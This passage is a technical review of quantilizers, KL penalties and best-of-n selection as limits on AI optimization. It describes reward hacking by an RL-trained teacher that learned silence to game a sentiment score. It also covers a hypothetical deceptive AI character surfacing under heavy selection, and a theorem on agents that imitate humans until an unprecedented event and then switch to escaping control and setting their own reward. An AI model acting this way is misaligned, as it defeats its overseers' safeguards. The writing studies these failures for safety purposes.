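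Jacob and colleagues therefore added a small amount of tree search, in which a program explores possible continuations before it moves. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the probability that Maia gives the move, and it shrinks as the search revisits the move. A constant, c, sets the size of the bonus, so a large c keeps the agent close to Maia and a small c makes it rely more on the estimated values. The next table gives their results for the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999.

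| Agent | Human moves predicted | Loss on human moves (nats) | Score against Maia without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia without search | 53.2% | 1.440 | – |
| Search, c = 10 | 53.6% | 1.429 | 72.2% |
| Search, c = 5 | 54.0% | 1.422 | 79.5% |
| Search, c = 2 | 54.3% | 1.418 | 88.0% |
| Search, c = 1 | 53.8% | 1.443 | 92.2% |
| Search, c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 1.529 | 94.4% |

As c decreases to 2, the agent gets stronger and plays more like a human, but below 2 it keeps getting stronger while playing less like one. Search also improved predictions more in slower games, where people have time to calculate. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 points worse, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to settings meant for a standard engine.

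The table also puts a lower limit on Maia's copying error, which a single measured loss can't do. Search doesn't change the entropy of human play, so the whole improvement in loss from 1.440 to 1.418 came from a lower forward KL. The forward KL must therefore have been at least 0.022 nats per move before search was added. A forward KL of that size is compatible with up to 2% of the model's moves being spurious, in which case a 0.01-quantilizer could play only spurious moves. Maia is very unlikely to be that bad, but its forward KL doesn't rule it out.

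For Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move simultaneously, Jacob and colleagues developed a different method, piKL. Each simulated player maximizes its expected score minus λ times the reverse KL divergence from an imitation model trained on human games. They tested piKL on a version of the game without negotiation. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as well as the imitation model did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that model. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without the penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human orders. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29% and 38% of human orders.

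These agents stay close to people in a weaker sense than a quantilizer does. A q-quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as its base distribution does. Under piKL's penalty, the odds between two actions are the imitator's odds multiplied by exp(d/λ), where d is the difference in their expected scores. If one set of orders is worth 0.05 more than another, on a scale where the whole game is worth 1, a λ of 0.1 shifts the odds in its favor by a factor of 1.6, which is milder than most quantilizers. A λ of 0.001 shifts them by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the human model provides almost no protection against a serious flaw in the score.

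### Blunders and rare moves

Chess researchers usually define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. All the models predict bad moves less accurately than good ones, although the Maia models predict bad moves better than the engines do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried to use their move-prediction networks to forecast whether a player was about to blunder. Networks trained specifically for that task did far better, reaching 71.7% accuracy on a test set in which half the moves were blunders.

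An imitator that gives blunders too little probability errs in the safer direction for a quantilizer. The missing probability goes to moves that are mostly better, so the imitator plays more carefully than the original players. The weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they copy when they play only their most probable moves. Jacob and colleagues explain that each player has particular bad habits, which a model of the whole group averages out.

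For the best players, the error seems to be in the opposite direction. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used engine analysis to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The adjustment reduced the loss by only 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2600, but by 18.5% for players above 3000 in blitz games, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The reduction was largest, at 41%, when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake and the human avoided it. The 41% is inflated because it excludes cases where the expert made the same mistake, but the 18.5% includes them.

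Maia-3 probably overestimates how often experts make bad moves that look natural, because experts reject those moves after calculating. This is a problem for quantilizers, since designers would want to copy the most careful people available, and those people's safe behavior may depend on checks that the model can't reproduce.

Builders of game-playing agents can limit this kind of error. *Amadeus* (2026) describes simulated games between models of individual players. Its programs consider only a model's five most probable moves, then use Stockfish to make the worse ones less likely, just enough to bring the play up to a human-like standard. This works because Stockfish evaluates chess moves reliably. Designers who could evaluate hidden harms as reliably could include them in the score and would not need a quantilizer.

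An agent can drop improbable moves without a judge. Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent considers at most 30 likely sets of orders for each player. In *Matilda*, the human's actual move is among Maia-3's 16 most probable moves in 99.7% to 99.9% of cases, so keeping only those 16 would lose very little human behavior. The imitator in the earlier example has a one-in-100,000 chance of launching a maximizer, so dropping every action with a probability below one in a thousand would prevent the launch. But this method needs a short list of actions. Any particular page of text, harmless or not, has a tiny probability, so the same cutoff would discard every page.

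Search can also lead an agent into positions that human games rarely reach. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested whether Maia still played like people in the positions that arose when it shared a game with Leela. Maia kept a human-like preference for captures and checks, and made fewer moves at the edge of the board than Leela did. But it didn't show the human reluctance to move pieces backward.

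A model can reproduce a weak player's mistakes even when it has the knowledge to avoid them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 blunders when asked to play like a novice but finds the best move when asked to play like an expert. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, whatever rating the network was imitating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%. The researchers chose positions that the network could already solve at a higher rating, so the knowledge had to be somewhere in its weights. Still, the result suggests that modest further training can make a model that imitates novices well stop playing like one.

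### What the records can show about R

To calculate R for a single position, a researcher needs to know how often people would choose each legal move there. Most chess positions occur only once, so the records contain one choice for each. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found about a million positions that came up more than ten times, but almost all were from the beginning or end of a game rather than the middle, where the choices are hardest.

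Even for a popular position, game records provide little information about rare moves. If 1,000 people have faced the position and none of them made a certain move, the move's true probability is very likely below 0.3%. An imitator that gives the move a probability of 1% is then very likely overstating it at least threefold. But if the imitator gives it 0.1%, the records are consistent with both a perfect estimate and one that is a million times too high. Such records can therefore show that R is large, but not that it is small.

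Researchers can learn more by pooling positions. They could collect a million moves that the imitator gives a probability of one in a thousand, and check that people made about 1,000 of them. But the count would be the same if people never made half of those moves and made the other half twice as often as predicted. The average would match the prediction even though R was infinite, and a quantilizer would choose the moves people never make if those moves scored higher on the proxy.

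Pooling works better when someone can define the type of move in advance. In 9.1 billion positions, a type of move that people make once in 100 million moves would appear about 90 times, enough to check the imitator's average rate. Chess researchers can do this for blunders because engines identify them. A designer who can't list the hidden harms doesn't know which types of action to count.

The records also have to come from humans. Carlson found that accounts labeled as bots or flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76% to 98% of the unfiltered data for ratings above 3000, but almost none of the data at club level. A model trained on the data above 3000 would mostly be copying chess engines, and it would still score as accurate when tested on more of the same data.

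The standard tests leave out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock because those moves are harder to predict. People blunder more under time pressure, so the published figures are least informative about the situations where copying human play is most dangerous.

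## Picking the best of many language-model samples

An engineer can easily approximate a quantilizer with a language model, without ranking every possible answer or knowing its probability. In best-of-n sampling, the engineer draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them with a proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. The proxy is often a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

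Best-of-n can return an answer a only if at least one of the n draws is a, which has probability at most n·p̂(a). It therefore never makes an answer more than n times as likely as the base model does, so n replaces 1/q in the cost bound. The expected cost is at most n times the imitator's and nR times the humans'. These bounds hold for any scorer, however inaccurate.

According to *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the base model's answers that score below it. With n at 100, the factor is 100 for the best answer, 37 at the 99th percentile and practically zero at the median. A 0.01-quantilizer uses a factor of 100 throughout the top 1% and zero below it, whereas best-of-100 returns an answer from the top 1% only about 63% of the time. To get the quantilizer's flat weights, an engineer can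 draw 1,000 answers and pick at random among the ten best, which also makes no answer more than 100 times as likely.

### How selection finds the imitator's mistakes

Suppose a fraction m of the base model's answers are errors, meaning text that the humans would never write, and that these errors score higher than all other answers. Best-of-n then returns an error whenever at least one of the n samples is an error, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. The table uses m = 1/10,000.

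| Samples, n | Best-of-n, errors score highest | Best-of-n, errors score like other answers | Quantilizer with q = 1/n, errors score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 100% |

Errors that tend to score as well as other samples are just as likely to be selected, so their share stays at m. Errors that score badly, such as gibberish, almost disappear. Best-of-n therefore removes many of a language model's mistakes but makes the high-scoring ones more common.

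Best-of-n can exceed n times the humans' expected cost only if the base model writes something that people wouldn't and the scorer ranks it above better answers. If the base model imitates people perfectly, this bound holds however bad the scorer is. If the scorer records every harm, the base model's harmful errors get low scores and are rarely chosen. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount does no damage, because the ranking stays the same.

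High-scoring errors are hard to notice in tests with few samples. Gui and colleagues prove that if true quality runs from 0 to 1, a defect confined to the highest-scoring fraction δ of answers can change the average quality of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. Finding no problems with best-of-100 is therefore little evidence that best-of-10,000 has none.

### Empty translations

In machine translation, a more thorough search has produced worse translations. A translation model gives every possible output a probability, and the software looks for the most probable one. The usual method, beam search, extends a small number of promising partial translations word by word and can miss the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that always finds it. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so the search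 can safely abandon a partial translation once it becomes less probable than a complete one already found.

An exact search for the translation model's most probable German output returned the empty string for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 30.3 with a beam of ten to 2.1 with the exact search. Beam search had missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences, and those misses had kept the translations usable. For sentences above 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty. In three other models, with different architectures or sizes, the empty string was the most probable translation for 26% to 48% of sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) also argues that imperfect search hides large flaws in translation models.

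Stahlberg and Byrne then required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original. Many of the results were only slightly longer than this minimum. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length corrected the lengths, but on the roughly half of the test set where they tried it, exact search still scored slightly below ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0).

They count the empty translations as errors in the model, but the scoring rule is probably partly responsible. A long sentence has so many acceptable translations that any particular one is very improbable. If one translator in a million submits a blank page by accident, a perfect model of translators could give the blank page a higher probability than any other translation, even though ordinary sampling would almost never produce it. These are also small models from 2018, and an exhaustive search is much more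 extreme than best-of-n. Still, the results show how an output that rarely appears in ordinary use can dominate when a program searches hard for a high score.

### Over-selection in recent experiments

Recent experiments on best-of-n mostly measure the scorer's errors. They check the chosen answers against known solutions or a better scorer, and don't measure how closely the base model matches humans.

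Huang and colleagues used the same small base model, Phi-3-Mini, with four reward models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They generated about 20,000 answers per problem, which let them simulate best-of-n for n as large as 8,192. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base model. The last column gives results for InferenceTimePessimism, their alternative to best-of-n.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
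|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The base model is the same throughout, so the whole difference between a 5.6% loss and a 13.1% gain comes from the scorer. InferenceTimePessimism uses a chi-squared penalty to limit by what factor it can raise an answer's probability, and the penalty's strength doesn't depend on the number of samples, n. It helps most with the weakest scorers, though the comparison favors it somewhat because Huang and colleagues tuned the penalty but left n at 8,192. Picking at random from the top 1% of the samples has a similar advantage, because drawing more samples brings the choice closer to a true 0.01-quantilizer without making the selection stricter.

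Huang and colleagues also prove a bound with a separate term for each of two problems. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-n compared with a good policy is at most about

C·log(1/ε)/n + ε·√n,

up to a constant factor and once n is large enough. C measures how rare the good policy's answers are in the base model, and ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base model's own answers. The first term shrinks as n grows, because good answers become likelier to turn up. The second grows, because more samples give the scorer more chances to be fooled.

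Spurious answers affect this bound only through ε. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets full marks from an otherwise perfect scorer. Then ε is only 0.01, which would look excellent in a test, but best-of-10,000 returns a worthless answer 63% of the time.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares over-selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. The researchers trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true ones, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs, the true score of the selected answer rose with the number of samples, n, and then fell. To prevent this, they recommend tuning n or picking a sample at random, with higher-scoring samples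 more likely to be picked. Both methods require some answers with true scores, which designers who can't state the hidden cost may not be able to get.

Under one theorem, the true score changes direction at most once as n grows, so an engineer could stop at the first peak. Gui and colleagues show that this depends on the scorer. If average quality rises and falls several times as the scorer's score increases, the quality of the best-of-n pick can also rise and fall several times as n grows. A scorer might go wrong slightly at n = 10, recover, and fail badly at n = 10,000.

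Gui and colleagues also looked for over-selection in 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing Python programs. On that task, picking the answer that one 7-billion-parameter reward model scored highest out of 32 lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random. Using a 340-billion-parameter reward model lowered it by 7.6 points, so a large scorer isn't necessarily safe. But problems that appear only with thousands of samples can't be detected with 32 answers.

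Their theory suggests one way the two faults could reinforce each other. If a scorer's errors are random but vary most on the worst answers, choosing the top-scoring answer from many can do worse than picking one at random, because the most extreme scores come from the answers that are scored least reliably. Spurious text is probably unlike anything in the scorer's training data, so the scores it receives may well vary the most.

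Results for other settings and measures are mixed. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that selection among a robot's candidate actions increasingly favors overrated ones as n grows. Weakening the preference for top-scored actions among 75 candidates helped only modestly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. This result is less reassuring for safety, because a disaster in one answer out of 100 lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point, however bad the disaster is.

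### A better human, or something else

Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a model trained on human text and prompted to describe how a good and extremely capable person would accomplish some task. The quantilizer samples 1/q descriptions and keeps the best. With one sample, the result is about as safe and useful as a random person who fits the prompt. With many, the best description might be the work of a biologist more brilliant than any now alive, or of an extremely capable present-day biologist on their best day. Jermyn worries that it might instead come from the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant biologist. He concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

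Even a perfect model of human text could produce the deceptive character, since people write stories about deceptive machines. The mistake would be to treat a model of everything people write as a model of what a capable person would do when given this task.

How often selection returns the character depends on how many other answers score as well. Suppose the character accounts for one answer in 10,000 and scores exactly as well as the best human answers. If one answer in 100 is a human answer of that quality, even very heavy selection returns the character only about 1% of the time. If the task is beyond any human, there may be no other answers that score as well, in which case the character's chance of being selected rises to 63% at 10,000 samples. Jermyn's worry is therefore most serious for tasks that people can't do, which are also the tasks where heavy selection is most tempting.

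One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agents when the training distribution really is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. The commenter said quantilizers aren't meant to make generative models safer, and thought an unsafe training distribution was a bigger danger than the loss of safety from filtering.

Another reply was that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn agreed that useful limits were doubtful. This objection is correct for an imitator that sometimes produces spurious text, but too strong for a perfect copy, because the theorem requires only that the humans' expected cost be finite.

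A third commenter suggested training the model on its own outputs, so that what it generates as "pretty good" biology research gradually improves. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden switch from a human character to a machine, but he also found a gradual path from an average human to a dangerous model plausible. Repeated training would also weaken the bound. If each round keeps the top tenth of answers and trains a new model on them, three rounds allow a factor of 1,000, and each round adds new copying errors.

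The prompt also selects among possible texts before any sampling begins. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) suggests modeling GPT-3, an early large language model, as a quantilizer whose q is the chance that a human would write the prompt. If that chance is one in a billion, an answer can be up to a billion times as common after the prompt as in human writing generally. Designers could instead compare the model with the people who would write something after such a prompt. But the training data may include few or no such people, so the model is likely to imitate them least accurately.

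### Counting selection in bits

Choosing one of 1,024 samples takes ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This is the basis of a 2021 criticism of quantilizers, which is that a q-quantilizer is about as good at any goal as a perfect optimizer whose entire output is log₂(1/q) bits long, give or take a constant.

The argument has two halves. If the base distribution consists of random strategies, a plan that takes k bits to specify has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ᵏ does at least as well as the best such plan. Conversely, an optimizer can choose from a fixed, random-looking list of samples from the base distribution. If the list has a few times 1/q entries, at least one will almost certainly be in the top fraction q, and specifying its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits. The argument's conclusion is that quantilizers fail too, since AI safety researchers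 had mostly decided that restricting an AI's output was an unsatisfactory way to control it.

That conclusion depends on the base distribution. Nearly all random motor commands leave a robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer choosing among them needs enough bits to specify a whole plan, and those bits could also specify a harmful one. If people instead steer the robot by joystick and succeed in making coffee half the time, two bits of choice are plenty for a quantilizer with a good model of those people, and every option is something a person might do. The equivalence also covers only how well the two agents score, not how much harm they do.

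Bits are still a convenient unit for copying error. In the earlier example, humans launch an unrestrained maximizer once in a billion times, so finding a launch among samples of true human behavior takes about 30 bits. The imitator launches one once in 100,000 times, so finding a launch among its samples takes about 17 bits. The difference of about 13 bits comes from the copying error and equals log₂ R.

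Jermyn notes that each extra bit of selection doubles the number of samples needed, so thirty bits would take about a billion. This gives some protection to a designer with a good copy, but selecting at every step removes it. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that carry out long computer tasks by issuing commands. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight actions and a second, more capable model chose which to carry out. Success rates rose by 5% to 10%, and the agents spent less time repeating failed commands.

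Choosing among eight candidates gives three bits of selection per turn, so ten turns give 30 bits from only 80 samples. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and the base model takes each step with a probability of one in eight. Without selection, it completes the plan about once in a billion attempts. If the selector mistakenly favors the harmful step at every turn, the agent completes the plan about 1.5% of the time. Choosing the best of eight finished attempts instead would raise the chance to at most eight in a billion. But Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on a user's own computer usually can't make eight separate attempts and keep one.

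## A language-model teacher that learned to say nothing

Unlike best-of-n, which only selects among a language model's outputs, reinforcement learning changes the model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. To limit the change, engineers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to KL(π‖p̂), where π is the agent they are training and p̂ is the model it started from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the agent in a region where the language is known to be reasonable, and the reward model's training data came from the same region.

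The starting model imitates human writers, so the penalty should discourage the agent from doing things people wouldn't do. Cohen and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail to do this even when the imitator is ideal. They also trained a language model to play a teacher, and it learned to ignore its student.

### Close to the copy and far from the human

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Cohen and colleagues show this by adding an agent to their coin example. The human never plays heads, the imitator plays heads with probability 0.005, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then zero and the forward KL from the human to the imitator is about 0.005, but the agent's divergence from the human is infinite.

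Splitting the agent's divergence from the humans into two parts makes the problem clearer:

KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖p̂) + Σ π(a) log [p̂(a)/p(a)]

Engineers control the first part. The second part is the logarithm of the factor by which the imitator overstates the probability of each action, averaged over the actions the agent takes. It can be as large as log R. Training for a high score tends to increase it when the overstated actions score well. In the maximizer example, an agent that always launches is about 12 nats from the imitator, and the second part adds another 9 nats that the penalty does not include.

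Engineers can't add the missing part to the penalty because, as *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out, a learner can't calculate KL(π‖p) without access to the expert's policy.

Cohen and colleagues don't attribute this to the KL constraint. If the base policy were the true human policy, a finite KL(π‖p) would guarantee that the agent never does anything the humans never do. Limiting the agent's total variation distance from its base policy instead would be much worse. They prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for the proxy. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could move 1% of its probability from ordinary actions to launching the maximizer, even if its base policy perfectly copied people who launch it once in a billion times.

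### An ideal imitator

In the coin example, a copying error defeats the penalty, but a good enough learner might not make such errors. To find out, Cohen and colleagues study Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, so shorter programs start with more weight. As data arrive, programs that predict them well gain weight, and the method's forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

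Its forecasts are extremely good by the usual standard. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) reviews the classical guarantee, which covers data from any source that a program can describe. The expected forward KL, summed over the whole sequence, is at most proportional to that program's length. This bound doesn't grow with the number of predictions, so the average error per prediction shrinks toward zero. But the guarantee covers only forward KL, which spurious actions barely increase.

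Suppose a company trains such an imitator on records of its clerks' work that end in 2029. The rule "act as the clerks do" fits all the records, but so does the rule "act as the clerks do until January 1, 2030, then do whatever maximizes the score." A careful learner will assign the second rule a very low probability because it is more complicated, but no record from before 2030 can rule it out.

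Theorem 1 of the paper turns this into a bound. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of 2030, and let U be the proxy utility.

1. Take any program that predicts the clerks. Write a second program that runs the first one until E happens, and from then on searches for a plan that scores above some target on U and carries it out.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These cover a way to recognize E, a way to compute U, a number that sets the target, and the code for the search. The second program's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the first one's.
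3. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so nothing the clerks do before then changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has a partner of this kind. When E happens, the partners together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring plan gives it. An agent that simply adopts the plan has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

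(The theorem's printed statement has a looser constant, dividing by log 2 where the proof allows multiplying.)

With Δ at 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million, so it would hardly ever switch by itself. The danger is that an optimizer looking for high-scoring behavior can find this unlikely switch and make it with a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the imitator.

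The argument doesn't depend on what the clerks would do in 2030, so it applies even if they are completely trustworthy. The KL divergence also doesn't depend on how long the agent acts after the switch. An agent with a KL limit for its whole lifetime can therefore imitate people until E happens, then use the whole limit at once. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about agents that could get the maximum reward by escaping human control and setting the reward themselves. Such an agent's utility function is just the sum of its rewards, which takes very little code to describe.

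### Why more records barely help

Adding more human records leaves fewer simple events that are unprecedented. If the records run to 2035, the arrival of 2030 is no longer unprecedented, and the optimizer has to wait for another event. However, Proposition 2 of the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

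The proof uses events of the form "this is time step T", each of which happens exactly once. Large round numbers have short descriptions because a program describing 10^k mainly needs to specify k, which is 6 for the millionth action and 12 for the trillionth. A record a million times longer therefore adds only about one bit to Δ, which roughly halves the share the theorem guarantees to the switch.

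An agent may wait a long time for the next power of ten, but there are other simple unprecedented events. Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of the past month with the simplest one from their second month of life. They also mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous training sets.

Solomonoff induction learns from the clerks' past reactions to surprises. If they have carried on normally through a thousand unprecedented events, it expects them to do the same at the next one. But programs that switch only at E also predicted all that normal behavior, so their share stays above 2^−Δ.

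Real agents also have to predict rewards in new situations. An agent that can do this well might be equally able to predict normal human behavior there, and a penalty based on that prediction would still constrain it somewhat. But rewards may carry over to new situations better than behavior does. People can recognize a cured patient even if the cure involved steps no doctor would have thought of.

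### From bits to quantilizers

Step 5 of the proof bounds a likelihood ratio, which is stronger than bounding KL, so the result also applies to quantilizers. The table shows the minimum probability that a quantilizer chooses the switching plan if it makes a single choice among whole courses of action and that plan scores highest.

| Extra program length, Δ | q = 1/100 | q = 1/10,000 | q = 1/1,000,000 |
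|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 bits | 0.01% | 1% | 95% |
| 40 bits | 1 in 11 billion | 1 in 110 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

This argument therefore doesn't apply to a quantilizer with a moderate q if Δ is large, and Δ could be very large. Cohen and colleagues describe the constant part of Δ as small, since it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But even 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, and 2^−800 is negligible at any q an engineer could use. A neural network trained on a lot of text about goals and planning might represent "maximize the score" much more compactly, but there is no standard way to measure its Δ.

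The theorem is more worrying for agents that select repeatedly. A quantilizer with q at 1/10,000 applies up to 13.3 bits of selection per decision, so 61 decisions could supply the 800 bits needed to switch, if those bits were spread across them. An engineer who thinks in nats per token could also miss the problem, because 800 bits over a million tokens is 0.0006 nats per token, which looks like an extremely tight limit.

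### The teacher and the student

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by setting up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model close to the state of the art at the time, wrote the student's lines and served as the base policy for the teacher. After each student reply, a small network called DistilBERT rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

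The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per nat of divergence, but couldn't find a setting that worked. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a strategy with enough reward, and a strong one kept it from learning anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network determined how much of the remaining budget to use and shifted Mixtral's probabilities by that amount. They raised the budget gradually from zero to its final value over the first half of training.

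They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it got much less reward than the others, which left six.

The teachers learned to say nothing, rather than to offer the encouragement and praise a designer might have expected, and the student usually said nothing back. DistilBERT rates an empty reply as neutral, so each one scores 0.5, and silent exchanges are short. If a silent exchange takes ten tokens and a friendly one takes 50, an episode has room for about 25 silent exchanges, totaling 12.5, or five friendly ones, totaling at most 5.

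The 20-nat teachers also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which fitted still more exchanges into the episode. The 10-nat teachers had too small a budget to change the spacing or to stay silent reliably, but they still used almost all of it on silence, with moderate success.

Most of the penalty came from the first few replies. Language models tend to continue patterns, so once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself becomes more likely to produce another, and the teacher incurs nearly no further penalty for continuing. The switching plan in Theorem 1 likewise incurs one penalty at the start and very little afterward.

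The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
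| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

Doubling the episodes to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the divergence from Mixtral allowed per token. After retraining, the 10-nat teachers still gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat teachers gave them more often, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token, which was only 0.04 nats for the 10-nat budget in the original episodes.

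### What a KL budget allows

A q-quantilizer multiplies any probability by at most 1/q, so its KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln(1/q) nats. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about one in 22,000, and 20 nats to about one in 485 million. For best-of-n sampling, the standard upper bound on the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 10 nats at about 60,000 samples and 20 nats at about 1.3 billion.

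These are large amounts of selection. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) considers only divergences below 10 nats, on the grounds that models trained beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. The teachers' smaller budget is at the edge of that range, and the larger one is well outside it.

The best-of-n figures are also rough. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true divergence, for example when the base model has only a few likely answers. Two agents with the same divergence may also behave differently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) finds that best-of-n and KL-limited reinforcement learning give exactly the same distribution when rewards follow one particular pattern, but not in general.

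For safety, the more important difference is that a KL budget doesn't limit the likelihood ratio. Suppose the imitator gives some disastrous action a probability of e^−100. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can take that action 10% of the time, because KL averages the log of the ratio over everything the agent does. A quantilizer with q = e^−10 would take it less than once in 10³⁹ draws. Designers can convert a quantilizer's q into a KL budget, but they lose the limit on the likelihood ratio if they rely on the budget alone.

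If an agent with a budget of 20 nats makes nearly every episode silent, Mixtral's probability of a silent episode must be at least about one in 485 million. If it is no higher than that, a quantilizer with q set to 1/10,000 would produce a silent episode about once in 48,500 tries, even if silence scored highest. Heavy optimization is therefore a large part of what went wrong with the teachers.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) describes a related weakness. An agent trained with a KL penalty can satisfy its objective by concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward answers while staying close to the base model in KL. The objective doesn't require it to cover the full range of acceptable answers.

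### Is the silence a copying error?

The teachers could have exploited a flaw in the reward even with a perfect copy of human conversation. To connect the result with copying error, Cohen and colleagues estimate how far the agent is from the humans. An agent that always behaves in a certain way is more than 10 nats from the humans if humans behave that way less than once in e^10, or about 22,026, conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They therefore guess that the agent is more than 10 nats from the humans while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral.

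This is plausible, but the arithmetic is exact only for an agent that is always silent, and the 10-nat teachers weren't. If an agent is silent in half of its conversations, the divergence must exceed 10 nats only if humans are silent in fewer than about one in 2 billion. For the 20-nat teachers, who were more consistent, the matching threshold is one in 485 million.

Mixtral's silence may also reflect its training documents, some of which contain dialogues with blank lines, such as worksheets for pupils to fill in or transcripts with missing text. A perfect model of such documents would give some probability to a page of empty replies, even though that is a poor imitation of how teachers talk. The experiment can't distinguish accurate imitation of documents from an ordinary copying error, because nobody knows the true probability of empty replies in documents or in teachers' speech.

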